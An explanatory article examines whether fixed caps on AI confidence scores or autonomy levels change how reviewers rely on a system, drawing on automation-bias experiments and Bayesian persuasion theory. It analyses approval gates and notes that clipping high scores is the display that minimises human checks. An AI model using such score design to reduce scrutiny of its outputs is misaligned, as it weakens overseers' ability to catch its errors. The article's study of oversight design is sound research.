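# Fixed caps on AI confidence and autonomy scores: do they change how people rely on a system?

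## What a capped score is and how reliance is measured

Many AI systems attach a score to what they produce. The score may be a percentage estimating how likely an answer is to be right, a trust score for an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions), or a grade that sets how much the agent may do alone. A cap, or ceiling, is a fixed maximum that the score cannot exceed, whatever the system computes. Designers who favour caps want people to still have a reason to check the system even when it is nearly always right. Whether a lower score makes people check has to be tested.

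Suppose an AI system recommends that an insurance company pay a claim. The system computes a 99% chance that payment is correct, but the reviewer's screen shows 90% because the designers made that the highest score it can display. She can pay the claim, refuse it, or open the file and check. The lower score may lead her to check claims she would otherwise have approved without checking. Or she may come to treat 90% as the top score and pay the claim without opening the file.

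No published experiment appears to have tested a fixed ceiling like this one by itself, and no single paper introduced the idea. The evidence comes from studies of similar designs, in which researchers lowered every score, replaced exact scores with bands, or had the system prompt a person for approval.

Some systems already have fixed limits on scores, mostly for other reasons. The forecasting site Metaculus accepts nothing above 99.9% or below 0.1% on a yes-or-no question. Its scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% on an event that then occurs would lose infinitely many points. With the limits in place, the worst possible result on its main scale is −897, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Turnitin's software estimates how much of a student's text an AI wrote. To avoid false accusations, it shows an asterisk in place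 of any score from 1% to 19%, as Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?* explains. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for grading AI agents, comes closer to a cap on trust. It combines ten component scores into a total out of 100, but the total can't exceed 30 if the agent's security score, or either of two others, is 29.9 or below. Unlike the insurer's cap, which affects the system's best work, this limit affects only agents that have failed on at least one of those three scores.

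### The number on the screen

A cap can limit the score a person sees, the score software uses to decide whether to send a case to a person, or the actions the system may take. People who argue about caps often treat these as the same, but they work quite differently.

Displayed confidence is the probability of being right that a system shows its user for one answer or action. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes how simple statistical models such as logistic regression calculate the probability of each possible answer directly. A neural network typically gets these probabilities from the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs of its last layer into numbers that add up to 1. Neither calculation guarantees that the confidence matches how often the system is right. When it does, the confidence is calibrated, so about 90 of 100 answers shown with 90% confidence are right.

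Suppose the insurer's system has calibrated confidence and computes a score of 0.80 for 40% of claims, 0.90 for another 30% and 0.99 for the remaining 30%. Over 1,000 claims it makes 113 errors, with 80 in the lowest-scoring group and 3 in the highest. The designers can keep displayed scores away from 100% in at least three ways. Clipping displays every score above the cap as the cap and leaves the others unchanged. Rescaling lowers every score by the same rule, here multiplying by 0.9. Coarsening replaces exact scores with a few bands, which isn't strictly a cap but also removes "99%" from the screen.

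| Computed confidence | Claims per 1,000 | Errors among them | Clipped at 0.90 | Rescaled by 0.9 | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 400 | 80 | 80% | 72% | below 90% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 90% | 81% | 90% or above |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 90% | 89.1% | 90% or above |

Clipping merges the two upper groups. The screen now shows 90% for 600 claims, but the system is right on 567 of them, or 94.5%. The displayed figure is too low, and it hides where the errors are. If the reviewer has time to open only 300 of those files, the true scores would lead her to the 0.90 group, where she could catch 30 errors. With the clipped scores she has to pick at random, and her 300 files will contain 16.5 errors on average.

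Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so she can still start with the lowest, and anyone who knows the rule can calculate the original scores. But every number on the screen is now wrong. For example, claims that show 72% are right 80% of the time.

The two bands happen to group the claims as clipping does, but the label "90% or above" accurately describes a group that is right 94.5% of the time, whereas a bare "90%" understates its accuracy. The position of the line between bands matters, since a line at 50% would put all 1,000 claims in the same band. Bands are common. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidelines, advises designers who must show confidence to consider categories instead of raw values. *KYA* (2026) describes a scoring system for AI agents that shows people risk scores of 61 and 77 both as "high".

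A low maximum score doesn't show that a system's scores are reliable, though readers can easily assume it does. *SenseAI* (2026) is a dataset of 1,439 judgements that language models made about financial sentiment. The models' stated confidence ranged from 55% to 84%, so a cap at 85% would not have changed any of these scores. Yet human reviewers corrected answers scored at 70% about as often as answers scored at 60%, so the scores were almost no help in deciding which answers to doubt. Even perfectly calibrated scores can have this problem. If the insurer's system showed its average accuracy, 88.7%, on every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to open.

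Some people apply their own cut-offs to a displayed confidence score. In the user study of *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one participant became very sceptical below 50%, another started to investigate below 45%, and a third followed the AI regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer. These are only a sample of free comments. Clipping scores at 90% would not move any case across a cut-off of 45% or 50%, but rescaling them to a maximum of 90% would lower a score of 52% to 46.8%, below the 50% cut-off.

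### The gate and the permissions

Often nobody looks at the score, and software compares it with a threshold and acts. An approval gate is a rule that sends an action to a person unless a score clears a threshold. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists low confidence among the usual triggers for halting an agent and asking for human input, along with sensitive data and irreversible operations. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) describes the same kind of rule outside agents, a filter that accepts some of the AI's marks automatically and flags the rest for a human grader. Stricter settings send more marks to the grader.

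The effect of a cap at a gate depends almost entirely on the threshold. Suppose an insurer automatically pays any claim that scores at least 0.95. Without a cap, 300 claims in 1,000 are paid automatically, including 3 errors, and a reviewer gets the other 700. If the designers clip only the number on her screen, the routing stays the same. If they clip the recorded score at 0.90 and leave the threshold alone, no claim can reach it, and she gets all 1,000. If the threshold is 0.85 instead, clipping at 0.90 has no effect, because the same 600 claims pass with or without it. Clipping the recorded score therefore either closes the gate completely or does nothing. Rescaling can reduce the number of automatic payments without stopping them all. At a threshold of 0.85, it cuts them from 600 to 300, because 0.90 becomes 0.81 and only the best group, now at 0.891, still passes.

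In the example with the threshold at 0.95, closing the gate gives the reviewer 300 extra claims to check for the chance of finding 3 more errors. The extra load may also make her worse at checking the other 700. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can suffer when requests come too often or under time pressure.

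A cap can also apply to an autonomy level instead of a probability. An autonomy level is a grade that sets which actions a system may take without asking a person. The best-known scheme for AI agents, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), names its levels after the user's role. They run from operator, who drives the work and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In their scheme, the developer chooses the level separately from how capable the agent is, so a very able agent still sits low on the scale if it has to consult its user before each action.

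That separation makes a ceiling on autonomy coherent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a limit on an agent's authority that no track record can raise. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) requires human approval for legal commitments and large refunds, however much trust the agent has earned elsewhere. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements as performance data come in. Its stated reason is that nobody can approve every step of a long chain of actions. Unlike a displayed number, a limit on permissions constrains the agent whether or not the reviewer pays attention, provided the software enforces it properly.

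### What counts as reliance

The effect of a displayed score depends on how the reviewer responds to it. Reliance is whether people accept, check or reject a system's advice. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own checking. Another is a shortage of time or attention, which can lead people to accept an output even when they have little confidence in it (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

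To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone. In the standard experiment, the participant therefore answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this design in 20. The comparison is informative only when the first answer and the advice differ. When they match, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

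In this invented example, a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the system on 30 of them. The system is right on 20 of those. The last two columns show how many times the participant does each thing without a cap on the displayed confidence and with one.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 15 | 12 |
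| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 5 | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 6 | 3 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 4 | 7 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several measures that researchers calculate from such a table. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the participant moves to the system's answer. Here it falls from 70% (21 of 30) to 50% (15 of 30). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. The agreement fraction is cruder because it counts every final answer that matches the system's. If the participant keeps the 70 answers that matched from the start, it falls only from 91% to 85%, because those 70 cases make up most of the total.

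The cap has reduced reliance by all of these measures, but it has not improved accuracy. With the cap, the participant resists wrong advice 7 times in 10 instead of 4, but takes right advice only 12 times in 20 instead of 15, so the total stays at 19 correct answers out of 30. The cap would look like a success in a study that reported only the switch fraction, and would seem to have no effect in one that reported only accuracy.

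*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the split matters. It tested whether written explanations improve people's use of AI advice. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall improvement therefore didn't come from catching more errors, which is what a cap is supposed to help people do.

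Studies also define over-reliance differently. If a participant's first answer and the system's advice are both wrong, and the participant keeps their answer, the older definition counts this as over-reliance. A newer one excludes it because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not be comparable. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay people or crowd workers, who may not behave like experienced claims reviewers.

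The two-step experiment matches the insurance office poorly because it makes people do the task once before they see any advice. An approval queue usually shows the recommendation first, and the reviewer may never form her own view. The experiments also tend to record whether people accept or reject advice, while a cap is meant to make the reviewer open the file. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking such behaviour directly, for instance by counting how often people click through to sources. They add that the usual measures fit chatbots badly, because a long conversation has no single moment of advice and a user may accept only part of an answer.

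Asking people how far they trust a system is much easier than measuring how much they rely on it, but the answers are an imperfect guide to reliance. Lee and See's standard definition, quoted in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and people act for many reasons besides their attitudes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described the AI as shallow and weak at mathematics but still relied on it heavily. Similarly, a reviewer with sixty claims to clear before lunch might report that a system showing 90% seems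 less trustworthy than one showing 99%, and still pay every claim without reading it.

Survey answers alone therefore cannot show whether a cap works. Researchers also need to measure whether the cap changes what people do with the advice and, if it does, whether they catch enough extra errors to make up for the good advice they reject and the time they spend checking.

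## The case for a cap: people stop checking a system that is usually right

If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who opens every file will usually find nothing wrong, and after a while she stops opening them. She then misses the rare errors. A displayed score of 99% gives her one more reason not to look. Supporters of a cap hope that limiting the score to 90% will leave her with enough doubt to keep checking.

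The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stop checking a system that is usually right, though it doesn't propose a cap. It describes a radiologist who, after enough scans with a very accurate AI, stops judging the images and only confirms what the AI found. It adds that people keep the skill of checking only by practising it, so a reviewer who no longer does the work may miss an error even when she looks.

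Some evidence supports this loss of skill. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, their detection rate without AI was 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats this as an early signal, since a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If the loss is real, a cap would help only if it got people to do enough genuine checks to stay in practice.

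A cap can make checking worthwhile for a reviewer who believes the score she sees. Suppose opening a claim file costs £20 of her time, a wrong payment costs the company £1,000, and she always spots an error when she looks. If she believes a score of 99%, a check saves £10 on average, which is less than it costs. If she believes a score of 90%, it saves £100. The break-even score is 98%, so any cap below that gives her a reason to open the file.

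But if 99% was accurate, she is now spending £20 to save £10. The cap helps only if she should have been checking already. The system may be overconfident. If claims marked 99% are really right 95% of the time, each check saves £50. Or she may check less than an accurate score would justify, because her attention wanders or because the company bears the loss while she does the work. Most research on automation bias concerns this second problem.

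### When the system misses something

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite other information that contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended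 a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

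The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The summary of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid did better, but in Skitka's figures this is true only of the events where the aid failed. A cap that made people always distrust such an aid could therefore cause more errors than it prevented.

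Errors of omission also occur with current medical AI. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

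A cap on confidence can do little about such cases. When a system misses a cancer, it reports no finding, so there is no score to cap. The same was true of the six events that the flight aid did not flag. A cap could affect these errors only if the system also scored its all-clears, for example by marking a scan "98% likely to be normal", and the designers capped those scores too.

### When the system gives wrong advice

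Errors of commission fit the argument for a cap better, because the person sees a recommendation and could doubt it. The best-known medical example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time.

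In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read text reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, given as a percentage, and a statement interpreting it. In some reports the estimate fitted the case, and in others it was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then graded the case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. The table shows how often people in the two experiments gave the right answer.

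| Task | Readers | With correct AI output | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mammograms | inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Grading mammograms | moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Grading mammograms | very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Choosing the next step | early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Choosing the next step | advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Early-stage residents' accuracy dropped most on malignant cases, where they chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. The wrong estimates were too low, making cancers look less dangerous than they were, so a 90% cap would not have changed them. A score that runs from harmless to dangerous needs a floor as well as a ceiling, like the 0.1% and 99.9% limits Metaculus places on its forecasts.

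Doctors who use language models make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other.

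The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each of those. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Training didn't prevent the problem, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

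All three experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap must come from good advice helping people, not only from bad advice harming them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below that baseline, so bad advice does harm. But correct support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, and a cap that made people ignore advice in general would put that benefit at risk.

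The experiments also contain far more errors than a good system makes. The suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the ChatGPT errors affected half the cases in the group that received them. This makes errors easier to study, but it doesn't reproduce the situation a cap is meant for, in which a reviewer sees hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. She might be even less vigilant after such a long run, but errors in a working system may also be easier to spot than ones that researchers planted to be plausible.

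*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, found much less influence. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. It did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the two sets of notes can look alike on average even if doctors accept most of the chatbot's occasional mistakes.

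### Experience and workload

Experience usually helps, but not reliably. In the mammogram experiment it reduced the effect of wrong advice but didn't remove it, whereas the advanced residents were hardly affected. A third study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% when they saw its alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it. With so few readers in each group, these studies can't show how much experience protects people.

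Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked the residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Early-stage residents gave the correct estimates a median of 4 and the wrong ones a median of 3. They trusted the wrong estimates less, yet they still chose the wrong next step in more than half of those cases. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median of 1. A cap gives people a reason to doubt an estimate but doesn't help them work out the right answer, and the early-stage residents seem to have lacked the knowledge to do that themselves.

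Workload probably matters at least as much. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automated systems poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected both novices and experts in the research they reviewed, and simple practice didn't fix it. The flight simulation fits this account, since the tracking task demanded constant attention. The ChatGPT trial can't show the effect of time pressure, because both groups had the same 75 minutes.

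People defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. How much the claims reviewer relies on the system therefore depends on the length of her queue and the thickness of the file as well as on the score. If she has three minutes for a claim that takes twenty to check, lowering the score from 99% to 90% doesn't give her enough time to check it.

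### Whether visible doubt makes people look

These experiments show that people often follow a system when it is wrong. The case for a cap also depends on high scores being part of the cause, and the evidence for that is much thinner. The flight aid's messages announced an event and a response without a score, and people still over-relied on the aid. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. If people over-rely on advice without a percentage, removing "99%" from the screen may not reduce over-reliance much.

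The flight experiment comes close to testing what happens when people underestimate a system's reliability. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but students estimated 81.4% and 81.9% on average. So they already believed roughly what a designer with a low cap would want them to believe, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

Lower confidence in the aid may have helped some students. In Skitka's table of correlations, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer wrong instructions they followed (r = −0.44), as supporters of a cap would predict. But the report's text contradicts the table, saying that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the table is right, careful students may have given low estimates because their checking revealed more of the aid's failures, rather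 than checking because they already doubted it.

A follow-up experiment in the same report tested a constant visible reminder. Half of the 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The reminder had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Neither did a second crew member, nor training that told people they must check every instruction. The only measure that worked was explaining to people beforehand what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

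The "Verify" label is probably the closest thing in this research to a cap. Both put a constant warning beside the system's output and leave the person to decide what to do about it. A capped score also quantifies the doubt, and an error rate of one in ten may be more persuasive than a single word. But in the insurer's example, clipping would give 600 of 1,000 claims the same 90% score, and the reviewer could learn to ignore it just as the students apparently ignored "Verify". General warnings have also worked poorly elsewhere. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been told that the system was unreliable.

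People can use reliability figures sensibly when they can compare the system with another source. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each question stated how often the computer and the gauges were right, for example 50% and 80%. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. But in a similar scenario about a nuclear reactor, the stakes swayed students towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, particularly when ignoring a real fault could have released radiation.

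Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges, since people who saw both readings weighed them reasonably. This complicates the case for a cap. A lower number might well change the decision of a reviewer who has already opened the file and seen that it contradicts the AI, but the cap is meant to get her to open the file. Experiments that vary the displayed number test more directly whether a cap can do this.

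### Making people answer first

A more forceful remedy for the same failure is cognitive forcing, adding a step to the interface that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The insurer could require the reviewer to record "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed this approach for AI advice in 2021. According to the research summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), it reduced over-reliance but often made the system less usable and less pleasant to work with.

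For a cap to work, the reviewer has to notice a number, draw the right conclusion from it and decide to do more work. If she answers before seeing the AI's output, she does some of the work before the AI can influence her. This could also reduce errors of omission, because she reads the file before she knows what the system has flagged. A cap can't reduce those errors when the system flags nothing.

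If the reviewer takes five minutes to form her own view of each claim, 1,000 claims take about 83 hours, and the system would have been right about 887 of them anyway. An insurer that bought the system to save labour would lose much of the saving, though it could require a first answer only on large claims or on a random sample. A cap is easier to introduce because it adds no time unless the reviewer responds to it, but she can also easily ignore it.

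Having people answer before they see the AI's output also doesn't guarantee that their final answer is independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a grade, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes just because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI, which could reassure them without prompting a second look at the image.

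In most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants already answer before they see the AI's recommendation. If answering first reduces over-reliance, these experiments may understate the problem in an approval queue that shows the recommendation first. The need for a remedy would then be greater than the laboratory figures suggest, although that wouldn't show that a cap is the right one.

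Designers can also make checking easier. Welzel and Vincent describe research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied on an AI less when verifying its answer took less effort than solving the task themselves. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations increased trust in both. Suppose linking each recommendation on the insurer's screen to the page of the file that supports it cut the cost of a check from £20 to £5. Checking a claim with an accurate score of 99% would still save £10 on average, so it would now be worth doing, and the insurer could keep showing the true score.

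## The case that a cap only relabels the score

A reviewer who knows that her screen never shows more than 90% can correct for the cap, much as people who set their clocks ten minutes fast soon learn to subtract the ten minutes. She can work out how often claims marked 90% are right and act on that figure, rather than assume that each has a one-in-ten chance of error.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about caps. It follows from the economic theory of information disclosure, which studies how one party's choice of what to reveal affects what another believes and does. The theory usually assumes an ideal reader who knows the rule that determines what is displayed and uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. The argument's relevance to real caps depends on how closely real reviewers resemble this ideal reader.

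### What a capped number means

The insurer's system scores 400 of every 1,000 claims at 0.80, 300 at 0.90 and 300 at 0.99. If the designers rescale these scores to fit under a cap, a reader who knows the rule can recover the originals, so she checks the same claims as she would without the cap.

She can't reverse clipping like this, because 90% on the screen could mean either 0.90 or 0.99. The best she can do is use the average for all the claims that show it. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, analyse this kind of display under the name "upper censorship", which reveals values below a cutoff and pools those above it. If s is the true score and c is the cap, a reader who sees c should believe that the chance of the system being right is

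E[s | s ≥ c],

the average true score among claims at or above the cap. For the insurer's system this is

(0.3 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.99) / 0.6 = 0.945.

So she reads a displayed 90% as 94.5%. A much lower cap wouldn't make her much more doubtful. With a cap of 50%, every claim would show 50%, and she would read that as 88.7%, the system's average accuracy. However low the cap, she would judge a claim at the cap to be at least as likely to be right as the average claim.

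She needs more information to correct for clipping than to undo rescaling. To undo rescaling she needs only the rule, but to get from 90% to 94.5% she also needs to know how common the scores above the cap are. The designers could tell her, or she could keep track of how often claims showing 90% turn out to be right. If she does that for long enough, she doesn't need to know that there is a cap.

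Taking the average also makes sense only if the cap is compulsory. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them. If he says only that it "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much, since otherwise he would have said so. A buyer who can tell that he is withholding something assumes the worst, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Similarly, a software vendor who could choose claim by claim between showing 99% and "at least 90%" would show 99% whenever he could, and readers would take "at least 90%" to mean exactly 90%. A compulsory cap removes that choice, so readers can't infer anything from the lack of an exact score.

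### How the reader's cut-off matters

When opening a file cost £20 and a wrong payment cost £1,000, the reviewer's cut-off for paying without a check was 98%. If opening a file costs £50, her cut-off falls to 95%, and at £70 it falls to 93%. The table shows how many claims in 1,000 she pays without checking at four cut-offs.

| Her cut-off for paying unchecked | True scores | Clipped at 90%, she knows what it means | Clipped at 90%, she takes it literally |
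|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 93% | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| 90% | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If the informed reviewer's cut-off is 95%, the cap takes her from leaving 30% of claims unchecked to checking everything, because 94.5% is below her cut-off. If her cut-off is 93%, the same cap doubles the unchecked claims from 30% to 60%. She used to open the files in the 0.90 group, but now she can't tell them from the 0.99 group, and 94.5% is high enough for her to pay both without checking. The errors she lets through rise from 3 to 33.

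An office with equal numbers of these two kinds of reviewer would leave an average of 300 claims in 1,000 unchecked, the same as before the cap, even though every reviewer had changed what she did. A study that reported only the average would show no effect.

The cap never leads a reviewer who takes the 90% literally to check fewer claims, so explaining it to her could do harm. If she checks any claim scored below 93%, she would go from checking all the claims to checking only 400 once the cap was explained.

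The cap can't make an informed reader more cautious overall, because her belief, averaged over everything she might see, has to equal the belief she started with. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds its theory on this constraint. Here, clipping lowers her confidence in 300 claims from 99% to 94.5% and raises it in another 300 from 90% to 94.5%. Her average confidence across all the claims stays at 88.7%, so the cap has moved doubt from some claims to others without adding any.

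Shifting doubt from some cases to others can still change many decisions, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get that result. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she thinks each of them is 50% likely to be guilty and convicts all 60. If the investigation had always revealed the truth, she would have convicted only the 30 guilty ones.

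For an ideal reader, a cap that rescales the score only relabels it, but a cap that clips the score can lead her to rely on the system more or less than she otherwise would.

A cap may reduce checking, which should worry its supporters. Kolotilin and colleagues consider a sender who wants a receiver to accept a proposal but doesn't know how good it must look before she will. If her possible thresholds cluster around a single peak, the display that gets the most acceptances is always some form of upper censorship, which shows low values exactly and hides differences among high ones. In the insurance office, accepting means paying a claim without checking it, so a designer who wanted fewer checks would choose this kind of clipping. This doesn't mean that every cap reduces checking, since the best cap for that purpose varies and can be so high that it hides nothing.

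A mirror-image result in the same paper is that designers who want as many checks as possible should pool the low scores and show the high ones exactly. If the screen merged the 0.80 and 0.90 groups, an informed reviewer would think both were 84.3% reliable. With a cut-off of 90%, she would then check 700 claims instead of 400.

### Why clipping can't help an ideal reader

A reviewer who sees the true scores can choose to treat 0.90 and 0.99 alike, so she can do at least as well with the true scores as with the clipped ones, and sometimes better. Blackwell (1951) made this idea precise in *Comparison of Experiments*. He called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the user can achieve any pattern of expected losses with the first that she could achieve with the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second source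 from the first without further knowledge of the truth. Clipping meets this condition because a program can compute the clipped score from the true one without knowing whether the claim is valid.

Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as whether the system is right or wrong about a claim. If one display is at least as good as another for every decision, then someone could produce the second by degrading the first. His 1951 paper left the general case open, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result beyond two answers. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that the better source spreads the reader's beliefs more widely around the same average. Here, clipping the scores reduces her possible beliefs from 80%, 90% and 99% to 80% and 94.5%.

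The loss is easy to calculate for the insurer. If the chance that the system is right is p and a check costs k pounds, the reviewer's cheapest option costs

min(k, 1,000 × (1 − p)).

She either pays for the check or accepts the expected loss, whichever is lower. If a check costs £50 (k = £50), she loses £50 on a claim at 0.90 and £10 on one at 0.99, an average of £30 across the two groups. Clipping leads her to believe that every claim in both groups is 94.5% safe, so she spends £50 checking each one. This costs her an extra £20 on each of 600 claims, or £12,000 per 1,000 claims handled. If a check costs £70, she checks none of them and lets too many errors through, which costs her an extra £9,000. Clipping costs her nothing only when she would have treated both groups the same anyway, as she would with a cut-off of 90%.

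Clipping removes some of the score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and defines it by how far apart an AI's confidence scores are for its correct and incorrect decisions. One way to measure it is to pick one correct and one incorrect recommendation at random and see which has the higher score. In the insurer's system, the correct one scores higher 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Rescaling doesn't change this figure, but clipping reduces it to 67%.

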